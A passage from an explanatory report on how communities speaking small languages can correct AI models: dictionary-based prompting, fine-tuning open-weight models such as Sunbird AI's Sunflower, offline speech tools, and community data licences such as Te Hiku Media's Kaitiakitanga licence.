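Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and its successors probably need fewer examples. Developers could also train their models to make better use of the dictionary entries and examples in a prompt. Šnajdr and colleagues did this with a small open model by rewarding it for good translations. Its average score on five languages absent from that training rose from 18 to 27 out of 100. If a large developer did the same, every community with a dictionary could benefit, including those whose language the developer had never considered.

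### Shared correction lists

*GLOSS-MT* (Owusu, Moore and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a shared list that works on its own. It translates English into Twi, a language of Ghana with tens of millions of speakers. The system first replaces English phrases with Twi terms from an editable dictionary, so "Our people have courage" becomes "Our *nnipa* have *akokoduro*". A translation model then completes the sentence. The researchers fine-tuned each model once to keep the inserted terms, and after that, editing a dictionary entry changed the translation.

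To test this, the researchers replaced every dictionary term with a different, usually wrong, Twi word. The two larger models used 95 to 97 per cent of the new words, and about 2 per cent of the original terms remained. Before fine-tuning, one of the translation models used 66 per cent of the inserted terms and another used 2 per cent, so a closed model without such training may follow a list less faithfully.

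A model that follows its list this closely will also copy the list's mistakes, so somebody must check each entry before it is used. Owusu and colleagues' dictionary was largely machine-made, and only 36 per cent of the terms inserted from it into Bible passages matched the human translation. Without a dictionary, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher overall than any of their systems. For a frontier model, a list is mainly useful for enforcing words that the community has chosen.

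A useful entry would contain the source term, the preferred form, its common inflections, the dialect and a full example sentence. Each dialect can have its own list. Southern Quechua speakers say *allku* or *ashko* for "dog" depending on where they live, so a school could load the list for its region. A community could also send the same entries to a developer as a batch of error reports, with the prompt and the wrong answer attached to each.

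### Who benefits, and at what cost

A correction in a tool's prompt reaches only the people who use that tool. Pupils using their school's translation app would get *langdaway*, but a relative who opened ChatGPT at home could still get "south". A list of corrections is therefore most useful in a tool that people already use, such as an online dictionary or a school's learning platform.

The tool must also send the material again with each request, so the cost rises with use. *Back to School* (2024) used grammar books of roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, sending a 100,000-token book with 10,000 requests would cost $1,000, while sending 800 tokens of retrieved examples with each would cost $8. Text in languages that the tokeniser splits into many pieces would cost more to send, but most associations could still afford retrieval.

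A correction supplied in the prompt works immediately. An editor can add a word in the morning and pupils can use it that afternoon, whereas a corrected web page may take more than a year to reach a model. If the entry is wrong, the editor can delete it, which is far easier than removing an error from a model's parameters. The community decides what goes on the list and can use it with another company's model. It should test the list again after switching, because Gemini and GPT-4o responded very differently to the same Quechua material.

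The tool sends the model's vendor a copy of every entry it puts in a prompt, and the community does not control those copies. Over thousands of requests, they could add up to most of the common vocabulary. The vendor's terms determine what it may do with them, and a user who rates an answer in ChatGPT or Claude may release the whole conversation for training, including any pasted word list. A community should check these terms, and the dictionary's own licence, before connecting its list to a closed model. If it doesn't want to share the material, it can use the same list with an open-weight model on its own computer.

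## Fine-tuning open-weight models

A community that runs an open-weight model on its own computer can also change the model's parameters. Once the model has learned a correction through training, the community no longer has to include it in every prompt. Training can also use whole books and archives. But the community must then do work that an AI company would otherwise do, including finding out what the training has made worse.

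Sunbird AI, an organisation based in Uganda, adapted an open-weight model to most of the country's 40 or so languages. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question in Acholi about how to apply for a passport (*karatac me wot*). ChatGPT took *karatac* to mean "kilometres" and interpreted the question as asking for the distance between two towns. Sunbird's model explained which office to go to.

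### Text, instructions and corrected answers

Projects like this one mostly repeat the ordinary stages of training on a much smaller scale. They begin with continued pretraining on the community's own texts, which can teach the model words and endings that were rare in its earlier training data. A South Sámi group, for example, would want texts that often use the construction "Mine are red trousers".

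Developers then fine-tune the model on instruction examples, which pair a request with a good answer. Sunbird trained the model to predict only the answer. When it also trained the model to predict the request, the model tended to repeat the user's instruction.

The last stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. A speaker's correction supplies such a pair. The model's "I own red trousers" is the rejected answer, and the speaker's version is the preferred one. RLHF would train a reward model on these pairs, but direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without one and adjusts the language model directly. For each answer, it calculates how far training has changed the answer's probability:

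d = log(probability now ÷ probability before this stage)

The loss for the pair is then:

loss = −log σ(β × (d(preferred) − d(rejected)))

Here σ is the same function as in RLHF, and β is a setting, often about 0.1. At the start both values of d are zero, so σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the speaker's sentence and halves the probability of the model's, σ gives about 0.53 and the loss falls slightly. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of d, it can fall while both answers become less likely. Adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer discourages this. Sunbird used this variant and found that training became more stable.

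### The low-rank method

Training every parameter takes a lot of memory, because the procedure stores several extra numbers for each value it adjusts. At a typical 16 bytes per value, a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 224 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. If W is one of these matrices, the adapted model uses W + BA instead, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank (the width of B and the height of A) is 16:

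values in W = 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

values in B and A = (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072

131,072 ÷ 16,777,216 ≈ 0.78 per cent

B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently or keep it as a separate file, called an adapter. Two hundred such additions would take about 52 MB at two bytes per value, compared with 28 GB for the 14-billion-parameter model. A community could therefore keep a different adapter for each dialect and use them all with one copy of the model.

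LoRA is less flexible than training the full model, because BA can change W in only 16 independent directions. That is often enough to make a model prefer one known form over another, but it may not be enough to teach it thousands of new words. Sunbird trained the full model on its Ugandan texts and used LoRA, with a rank of 16, for the instruction examples. The low rank also made the model less likely to memorise a small set of examples.

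### Schoolbooks, talk radio and 3,073 instructions

Much of the writing in Ugandan languages is not on the web. Akera and colleagues scanned out-of-print books, textbooks and language guides, and collected dictionaries, proverbs and folklore. They also transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from the radio station Simba FM, using a speech recogniser they had fine-tuned on ten Ugandan languages. They added web text, Bible translations in 28 languages (some in archaic forms) and their own collection of 25,000 sentences, professionally translated into languages such as Luganda, Acholi, Ateso and Lugbara.

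For some languages with little text, the team trained a separate translation model on all their translated sentences and used it to translate English sentences into more training text. This raised performance in early trials, although the Norwegian experiments showed that such text can make a model less fluent. After the team removed duplicates and clutter, the collection came to about 750 million characters, or very roughly 100 million words, some of them English. Iceland gave OpenAI about forty times as much text for a single language.

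Sunbird's base models were the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. After continued pretraining, Sunbird fine-tuned them on just 2,347 translation examples and 726 general ones. The fine-tuned models translated well but were poor at conversation. They produced made-up facts and sometimes got stuck. For example, one model repeated a single word over and over when asked for a job application letter in Rukonjo.

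Sunbird built DPO pairs to reduce both faults. In one pair, the preferred answer uses *Kabaka* as the title of the king of Buganda and the rejected one uses *Mwami*. In another, the preferred answer is a proper letter in Rukonjo and the rejected one is the endless repetition.

### How well Sunflower translates

To test the models, Akera and colleagues worked with Makerere University to produce translations in the 31 languages for which they could find a professional translator. A language model wrote five English sentences for each of 20 situations, such as a bank transaction or a visit to the doctor. The translators then put all 100 into each language. The table gives the average score in both directions for some of the languages. The metric, chrF, resembles chrF++ but counts only letter sequences, and the scores here run from 0 to 1.

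| Language | Sunflower 32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Luganda | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Acholi | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Ateso | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Lugbara | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Dopadhola | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pokot | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Akera and colleagues report that Sunflower scored highest in 24 of the 31 languages. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.40 across all 31, compared with 0.19 for the Qwen model it started from. Its largest leads over Gemini were in Lugbara and Ateso, two of the languages with professional translations in the training data. Other models beat it in the biggest languages, which the closed models already handled well, and in a few others, such as Pokot, where every model did badly.

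Sunbird both trained Sunflower and designed the test, so some of Sunflower's advantage may come from having learned the spellings and phrasing that Sunbird's translators prefer. But this could hardly explain why its Lugbara score is nearly double Gemini's. The closed models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors have probably caught up in some of these languages.

### Volunteers and #breakthesystem

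Sunbird asked volunteers to look for faults the scores would miss. Speakers of several Ugandan languages met to try the models in person. Others took part online through a campaign called #breakthesystem, which mainly asked people to find bad translations. The volunteers also looked for unsafe and biased answers. Sunbird turned the problems they reported into new training data, such as extra instruction examples, and trained the models again.

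This loop is much shorter than the one for someone who clicks a thumbs-down in ChatGPT. The people who read the reports speak some of the languages, decide what goes into the training data and can ask the volunteer to try again. Akera and colleagues also argue that a local team can assess failures faster and with more nuance than a distant one that relies on contractors. But they don't say how many faults the volunteers reported or how many the extra training fixed, so the evidence that the loop worked is mostly their own description.

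The models still generally did not understand slang, and they answered questions about people who did not exist. They were also unreliable when translating single words, so a pupil looking up a word would do better with a dictionary. If a word had meanings in more than one language, the models gave only one.

Sunflower also sometimes replied in the wrong language. When asked a question in Dopadhola, which had very little training text, it could answer in Acholi, a related language with much more. One of the paper's sample answers seems to contain a similar error. A user asks in Rutooro what to do about a child's fever, and the answer uses *oshemereire* for "you should", a form that looks like Runyankole. Training related languages together is one of Sunbird's main methods because what a model learns from Acholi can help it with Dopadhola, but it also makes the two easier to confuse.

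In 2026, Sunbird AI tried to correct this in *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, a preview of a smaller model for 67 African languages. It added a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for keeping to one language, among other things. Sunbird has not published how often the new model still replies in the wrong language.

### Other regional models

Some developers prefer to train a model from scratch. Vambo AI, a South African startup, did this with MORENA, an open-weight model for 12 African languages, English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). MORENA has only 1.5 billion parameters, but *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it beat larger models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a language benchmark. Training from scratch lets a developer choose a tokeniser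 that suits its languages and avoid inheriting patterns from English. But it requires enough text to teach the model everything, and most of MORENA's languages, which include Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, have many millions of speakers. For Dopadhola, starting from an existing model is the only realistic choice.

Fine-tuning can also improve a tokeniser to some extent. Akera and colleagues describe how SEA-LION, a model from Singapore for 11 Southeast Asian languages, gained extra tokens for scripts that its base model split into too many pieces. The model has had no training on a new token at first, so adding tokens works only with plenty of further training.

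Speakers can correct training data before a model learns from it, as they did for Crane AI Labs' Swahili Gemma 1B. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* explains that a computer generated much of the text and local language experts checked and corrected it. This lets a few experts produce more examples than they could write from scratch, but the sentences may still sound translated unless the experts rewrite them thoroughly. The model is small enough to run on a phone.

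### Small offline models with a closed vocabulary

A community can avoid invented answers altogether by giving up open conversation. *Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) proposes speech models that recognise only a fixed list of words and work offline. The models would fill in forms, such as farmer surveys, for people who cannot read the questions.

To add a word, speakers record it five to ten times on the device. A small program already trained on speech in many languages turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the word. When a farmer answers a question, the program converts the answer in the same way and compares it with each word's average. If the similarity is 0.8 for "maize" and 0.6 for "millet", and the threshold is 0.7, the program enters "maize" on the form. If neither word reaches 0.7, it rejects the answer.

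If such a system mishears the local name of a crop, a field worker can correct it within minutes by adding new recordings, without further training. Each word takes about 512 bytes, so a list of 25 adds 13 KB, and the whole program should fit in roughly 200 KB. Fendji also suggests converting existing digital forms automatically, since their drop-down menus already list the permitted answers.

The program can still choose the wrong word from its list, which could do harm in a health survey. It is also unclear how the program would handle numbers, because nobody can record every possible quantity in advance. The size figures are estimates from earlier work, and Fendji has not yet built the system or measured its accuracy on real speech.

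Other offline models can translate sentences that nobody recorded beforehand, though they may translate them wrongly. In September 2026 the research arm of Tether, a cryptocurrency company, released models of this kind for 19 African languages that run on phones and laptops (Whitehead, 2026, *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages*). UNICEF's *AI in Play* describes speech recognition for children in Mali that cut the share of wrong words in Bambara from 42 to 22 per cent by April 2026. A system that recognises only a fixed list of crop names should make fewer errors, but it couldn't transcribe a child's story.

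### Lost abilities and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can damage what a model already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training changes the parameters to suit the new text, and nothing in the procedure protects skills that the new text doesn't use. A common precaution is to mix in material like the original training data. Akera and colleagues, for example, included conversations in their continued pretraining text so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions.

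It is hard to tell how well this worked. On multiple-choice exam questions translated from African languages into English, Sunflower 32B scored 40.1 per cent and the original Qwen scored 31.9, so Sunflower seems to have lost nothing. But the test probably suited Qwen badly, since guessing would score about 25 per cent and Qwen normally does far better than 31.9 on exams in English. A fairer check would run both models through the same English, mathematics and coding tests, using the settings each developer recommends.

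A model can also be fitted too closely to the kind of language in its training data. Fendji cites tests in which models adapted to the formal Nigerian Pidgin of the BBC scored at least 76 out of 100 on that variety but only about 54 on everyday speech. If all of a community's corrections come from teachers, the resulting model could be worse at understanding teenagers.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, for similar reasons. A few thousand new examples in which the model always helps may teach it to help with dangerous requests too, even if every example is harmless. Sunbird's volunteers tested Sunflower for safety, but Akera and colleagues give no figures for refusals before and after training. For the 2026 model, Sunbird lists rewards for translation, factual accuracy, keeping to one language and following instructions, but none for safety. On its page, Sunbird also names the base version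 of Qwen3.5 as the starting point, which has not had Alibaba's assistant training. If so, how well the model refuses depends only on Sunbird's training.

A community can reduce the risk by including refusals in its own language among the instruction examples. It should also send the same set of dangerous requests to the model before and after training, in English and in its own language. If the model will give health advice, the community needs to check its answers to ordinary questions just as carefully, because a mistranslated dose can do more harm than a missing refusal.

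### Costs and the next base model

The computing itself is cheap. Continued pretraining of Sunflower 32B took about 8 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 64 chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that is $256. The 14-billion-parameter model took 24 chip-hours, or $96. Failed attempts add to the cost, especially since Akera and colleagues found the results highly sensitive to two training settings.

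Keeping a model available costs far more than training it. Running one such chip all year at the same price would cost about $35,000. A smaller model greatly reduces this cost, and Sunbird offers a compressed version of its 9-billion-parameter model that runs on a free online service. But the largest cost is probably people. The Sunflower paper has 14 authors, and the project also needed translators in 31 languages, partners such as Simba FM, and grants from the Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre.

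Whenever a better base model appears, a community has to repeat much of the work to use it. An adapter stores changes to one model's matrices, so it does not work with another model. In 2026 Sunbird repeated its training on Qwen3.5 and on Google's Gemma 4. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, the Gemma version also understands speech, but it is much smaller and averages only 0.25 in Lugbara. The Qwen3.5 version scores 0.39 and the original Sunflower 32B scored 0.42, though possibly on slightly different tests. A newer base model does not guarantee better Lugbara, particularly if it is smaller.

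A community can reuse its texts, instruction examples and corrected pairs with any model, so it should store them carefully and expect to replace the model every year or so. The rejected answers in the pairs may need updating, because a new model will make different mistakes.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six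 months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot see in advance.

However, few communities could fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), almost a hundred times as many as the larger Sunflower model. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 43 H200 chips. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a home computer's graphics card lagged behind frontier models by up to a year.

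These estimates come mostly from tests in English, mathematics and programming. Skorobogat and colleagues found in translation tests that leading open models can be much further behind in small languages. Fine-tuning can put an open model ahead on a single task. Sunflower, for example, translated Lugbara better than closed models that easily beat it on general knowledge. On exam questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Sunflower 32B averaged 41.7 per cent and GPT-4o 64.8 per cent. A community that fine-tunes a small model today may get better grammar from it than from ChatGPT but less accurate answers.

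### The objection that only a copy improves

Fine-tuning an open-weight model does not change the frontier models that most people use. An Acholi speaker who asks ChatGPT about a passport gets the same answer whether or not Sunflower exists. The corrected copy may also have few users. Sunbird AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has shown 869 downloads for Sunflower 14B and 36 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

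Fine-tuning a downloaded copy does leave the frontier model unchanged, but a copy that runs a public service can reach thousands of people who never choose a model themselves. Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* describes a voice service for farmers in northern Uganda, which Sunbird built with the non-profit Amara Hub. The farmers get agricultural news by speaking their own languages, and many of them would struggle to type a question to ChatGPT. If a school or clinic runs such a service on a corrected copy, that copy is the model its pupils or patients use.

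A corrected copy can also improve the answers people get from a frontier model. The local model could translate an Acholi question into English, pass it to a closed model and translate the answer back. Akera and colleagues' exam results give this approach some support. Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.8 per cent of the questions correctly in the three African languages and 40.7 per cent when they were first translated into English. The strongest closed models now lose little accuracy when they read a larger language such as Yoruba directly, so translating first makes most sense for languages like Lugbara. It also adds the local model's translation errors to the closed model's own, and questions about local customs may lose their meaning in translation.

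### Ways back to the frontier models

The data is more likely than the model to reach a frontier company. A developer is unlikely to copy Sunflower's parameters into its own model, but it can train on the sentences, as Meta did with Iceland's open speech recordings, and use the translations as a test. Sunbird has published its test set. It has also released the 2026 models under the permissive Apache licence, so a company could use Sunflower to produce Lugbara text for training. That would be quick, but the company's model would also learn Sunflower's mistakes.

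Wikipedia offers a less direct way to correct frontier models. Sunbird AI reports on its blog that Sunflower is speeding up the work of Wikimedia volunteers in Runyankole, who had few digital tools for creating content. Articles corrected by good editors would add to the text that every developer collects. If volunteers publish Sunflower's drafts unchecked, Runyankole could end up in the same loop as the Greenlandic edition, which filled with machine-made text.

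Companies that sell closed models have sometimes let customers fine-tune them. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version that only the customer can use. This gives a community a stronger starting model and spares it from needing its own hardware, but the public version stays the same unless the company agrees to train it on the examples too. The community also cannot download the private version, and it loses access if the company withdraws the model. Fine-tuning also requires a base model that already knows the language reasonably well. Iceland tried it on GPT-3 with 300,000 examples, which were not enough to make up for the model's weak Icelandic.

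Competition might put pressure on the companies. A senior official launched Sunflower in October 2025, and *Artificial Intelligence*, from Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, presents it as a home-grown alternative to imported systems that overlook the country's languages. A government with a working alternative has more bargaining power when a company offers its schools a chatbot. Google DeepMind has also noticed Swahili Gemma, and its page about the model has a chart comparing it with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 Mini. But Swahili is a large market, and no company will lose many customers because its model is bad at Dopadhola. For the smallest languages, a published test that embarrasses several companies at once may be more effective than a rival product.

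## Datasets under community licences

A community that has collected data like Sunbird's can give it to a frontier company under a community licence, a set of conditions written to keep control of the data or to secure a share of the benefits. Iceland let any developer use its texts for free, but a community with its own licence could ask for a fee or a say in what the company builds.

How much a company will offer depends on what it can do without the data. If it has already scraped ten years of a newspaper's articles, an eleventh year will barely improve its model. A community is in a stronger position if it has recordings of elders, unpublished manuscripts or speakers' corrections of a model's answers, because no crawler can reach them.

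Payment by volume would be a poor bargain for a small language. Suppose a company set aside a billion dollars and divided it equally among the ten trillion words it trained on. The South Sámi text collection, with about two million words, would earn:

2,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 × $1,000,000,000 = $200

A community would do better to ask for a fixed fee, or for work that it needs anyway, such as transcribing its archive.

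### Te Hiku Media's archive and speech recogniser

The best-known community licence comes from Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. The broadcaster belongs collectively to five Māori iwi (tribes) and began as a radio station in 1990. Te Hiku Media's *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) reports that it digitised thousands of hours of archived audio but found that transcribing native speakers by hand was very slow. In 2018 it won public funding to teach computers to transcribe them.

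A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the correct text, so Te Hiku asked people to read Māori sentences aloud into an app. It collected over 300 hours in the first ten days, according to ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. More than 2,500 people took part, averaging about seven minutes each. Te Hiku also had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers. It attributes much of its success in gathering data to the trust it had built with Māori communities, and a foreign company would struggle to get the same response.

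The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku cut its error rate from 27 to 10 per cent while its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. The team also switched to a newer model design, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives an accuracy of 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. NVIDIA makes the software that Te Hiku used, and Te Hiku measures its error rate on test sentences it chose itself, so these figures are hard to compare with those of other recognisers.

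Te Hiku once held back a new version even though its error rate had improved. Native speakers in the far north commonly pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The team suspected that the cause was the 930 hours of English it had just added, since English usually spells an *h* sound with the letter *h*. It then added about 90 hours of Māori from the volunteers' recordings, which had plenty of regional variation, and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. That corrected the fault well enough for the language specialists to approve the release. Without those 90 hours, a company would have had much more difficulty correcting the fault and might never have noticed it.

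### The Kaitiakitanga licence, clause by clause

Te Hiku has written several versions of its *Kaitiakitanga* (roughly "guardianship") licence for different tools, all with much the same introduction. In it, Te Hiku argues that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, so opening everything would mainly help others and expose Māori to a new, digital colonisation.

Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the use of its speech technology through an API, which lets other people's software use a tool over the internet. Under the first clause, Te Hiku remains the guardian (*kaitiaki*) of the tool but does not claim to own the data behind it. Anyone who sends recordings through the API remains the guardian of those recordings and decides whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its services.

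Rongo, a pronunciation app, processes speech on the phone, and nothing leaves the phone unless the user chooses to share it. Under the app's version of the licence, a user who shares a recording makes Te Hiku Media the guardian of both the recording and the scores the app gave it. Te Hiku may then use them to improve its models or for Māori-led research on pronunciation. A person who clicks a thumbs-down in ChatGPT also shares the conversation, but OpenAI does not promise to use it for the good of the language.

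Only people whose intentions fit Māori values and *tikanga* (customs and protocols) may use the API. Kukutai (2024) writes in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that Te Hiku decides who qualifies and that applicants must sign a legally binding agreement.

Kukutai also lists the forbidden uses, which are surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, meaning Māori control over Māori data. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, for its transcription website, repeats the ban on building Māori datasets and language models. Without this ban, a company could run years of Māori radio through Te Hiku's recogniser and train a rival product on the transcripts. OpenAI similarly forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing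 models.

Any benefit from the data must go back to its source, and Te Hiku reinvests it in the language. The licence sets no percentage, so a company wanting to sell a Māori product would have to negotiate one.

The licence is also a "living license", which Te Hiku may change as it sees fit. A company's lawyers would probably object, because the terms could change after the company has paid for training. A signed contract could avoid this by fixing the version that applies. Other communities need Te Hiku's approval to copy the licence, but Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) points them to a practical guide to writing their own.

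### Charging by location

Researchers in Africa had a related complaint about open licences, which give a student in Nairobi the same terms as one of the world's richest companies. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, criticises standard licences for imposing a single approach on communities with very different customs. The Nwulite Obodo licence (NOODL) therefore gives users different terms depending on where they are.

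| | CC BY | Kaitiakitanga (API version) | Nwulite Obodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone | People whom Te Hiku approves | Anyone, on terms that depend on location |
| What users owe | Credit to the source | A return of benefits to the source | Credit, plus royalties or other benefits from users outside developing countries |
| Main restrictions | No extra conditions on others | No surveillance and no building of Māori datasets | In developing countries, sharing only under the same licence and only with other developing countries |

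In *NOODL. An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) presents the NOODL licence as a response to open licensing's failure to deal with unequal power. Under the licence, African researchers can use African data freely, but Google is still expected to pay.

The division by location could be hard to apply. Google could ask an office in Kenya to download the data, and a Kenyan startup might store its files on a server in Ireland. The requirement to share under the same licence also makes datasets hard to combine. Wikipedia's licence has a similar requirement and forbids extra conditions, so a researcher who merged Wikipedia text with NOODL text into a new work could not easily satisfy both. A project like Sunflower, which drew on radio, schoolbooks, Bibles and the web, would soon face many such conflicts.

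The Esethu licence requires foreign companies that use the data to fund the collection of more language data, according to Lelapa AI's *A Global First*. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on a speech dataset in isiXhosa, a South African language with millions of speakers. A company might accept this requirement more readily than an ordinary royalty, since its payment produces data it may want later.

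Communities also need somewhere to host licensed data. Mozilla's Common Voice project put volunteers' recordings in the public domain. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, objected to this in a talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), comparing the collection with museums that took Indigenous artefacts in the eighteenth century. Mozilla has since created the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where suppliers choose the terms for their datasets and users must accept them before downloading. The community then at least knows who downloaded a copy, but it still can't control what happens to the data on that person's computer.

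### Whisper's 1,381 hours of Māori

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, wrote the best-known criticism of it for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. The Open University's *Cultural Case Study* reprints much of their argument. The training data included 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 of Hawaiian. For Māori that is a tiny share of the whole:

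1,381 ÷ 680,000 ≈ 0.2 per cent

OpenAI trained Whisper on more than four times as much Māori audio as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in ten days, and had not asked Te Hiku for any of it. OpenAI didn't explain in its Whisper paper where the audio came from. Mahelona and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had scraped it from the web, and asked who had given the company the right to do so.

Some of the 1,381 hours may not be Māori. The same OpenAI paper reports that most of the supposedly Welsh audio in its translation data was English, mislabelled by a language identifier. A smaller total would weaken the claim about how much OpenAI took, but not the objection that it took recordings without permission.

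Mahelona and colleagues were at first excited about fine-tuning Whisper for Māori and English. They objected mainly to who makes the decisions and who earns the money. They argue that only Māori should sell Māori language services, particularly since non-Māori once tried to wipe the language out, and that Māori should decide whether Siri speaks it. They also warn that an authoritarian government could adapt an open model like Whisper to spy on an Indigenous people. Te Hiku's licence forbids surveillance, but once a model's parameters are public, nobody can stop a government from using them that way.

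A licence gives a community little power over a company that can already get the data it wants from other websites. Te Hiku had kept tight control of its own recordings, but OpenAI found recordings of Māori elsewhere. Companies have also found Māori text elsewhere. *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (Winkless, 2026), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that by May 2026 ChatGPT and Claude could answer questions fluently in the standard Māori used in schools and on national television.

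### A Māori voice and its guardians

Companies have much less material in the dialects. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from recordings of one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa. The team paid her for the work. They began with 4.5 hours of readings from books, then had her read a list of sentences and words, some of them very rare, which brought the total to 7 hours and 45 minutes.

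Vowel length was one of the main difficulties. *Keke* means "cake", *kēkē* means "armpit" and *kekē* means "to creak". Training went far better when Eng first converted the text into symbols for sounds, so that the model did not have to learn how each letter is pronounced. The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. Sixty-eight fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell recordings of her from the synthetic voice and were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

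Keegan has not released the voice publicly. Under ordinary intellectual property rules it belongs to Katipa, but he argues that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective. In May 2026 he was discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. In the meantime, a Wellington company, Catalyst IT, was donating a year of hosting and computing.

Keegan hopes that other iwi will use the same method, and that each will one day own a language model that speaks as its people do. Eight hours of speech is a realistic target for many communities, though a language model needs far more data than a voice does. The voice also gives the iwi bargaining power, because a company that wanted its assistant to sound like Waikato would have to negotiate with them or find another speaker.

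### Contracts, copyright and borders

A licence is easiest to enforce against someone who has signed it. If a user of Te Hiku's API builds a Māori dataset that the licence forbids, that user has broken a contract and Te Hiku can sue. But if the user posts the dataset online and an AI company's crawler copies it, Te Hiku would have to rely on copyright, because the company has not signed the licence.

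Copyright protects a particular text or recording, but not the words and grammar of a language. Anyone can learn from a licensed dictionary that *mātua* means "parents" and write it on a public web page. Some countries also let developers copy protected material for training. EU law allows commercial text and data mining of material a developer can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. Japan has a broader exception. In the United States, judges decide case by case whether training counts as fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

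If copyright law already allows a use, a notice on a web page cannot forbid it. By its own terms, CC BY does not restrict uses that a copyright exception covers. A community that posts its texts on the open web under a strict licence may therefore get little more protection than Iceland has. The same licence has much more force when people must log in and sign before they can see the data, because a company that bypasses the login has no lawful access.

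Indigenous communities also struggle to get courts to recognise that a group can own knowledge. Kukutai calls the lack of enforceable rights a formidable barrier and notes that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence. Michael Running Wolf, who builds speech recognition for Native American languages, explains in RNZ's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them. He adds that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data. He raises the option of an Indigenous data cooperative, which could collect payments for many communities and might also share the cost of lawyers. Te Hiku's team is too small to answer every enquiry about its licence,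 so it would find it hard to pursue a case in California alone.

### Finding and removing misused data

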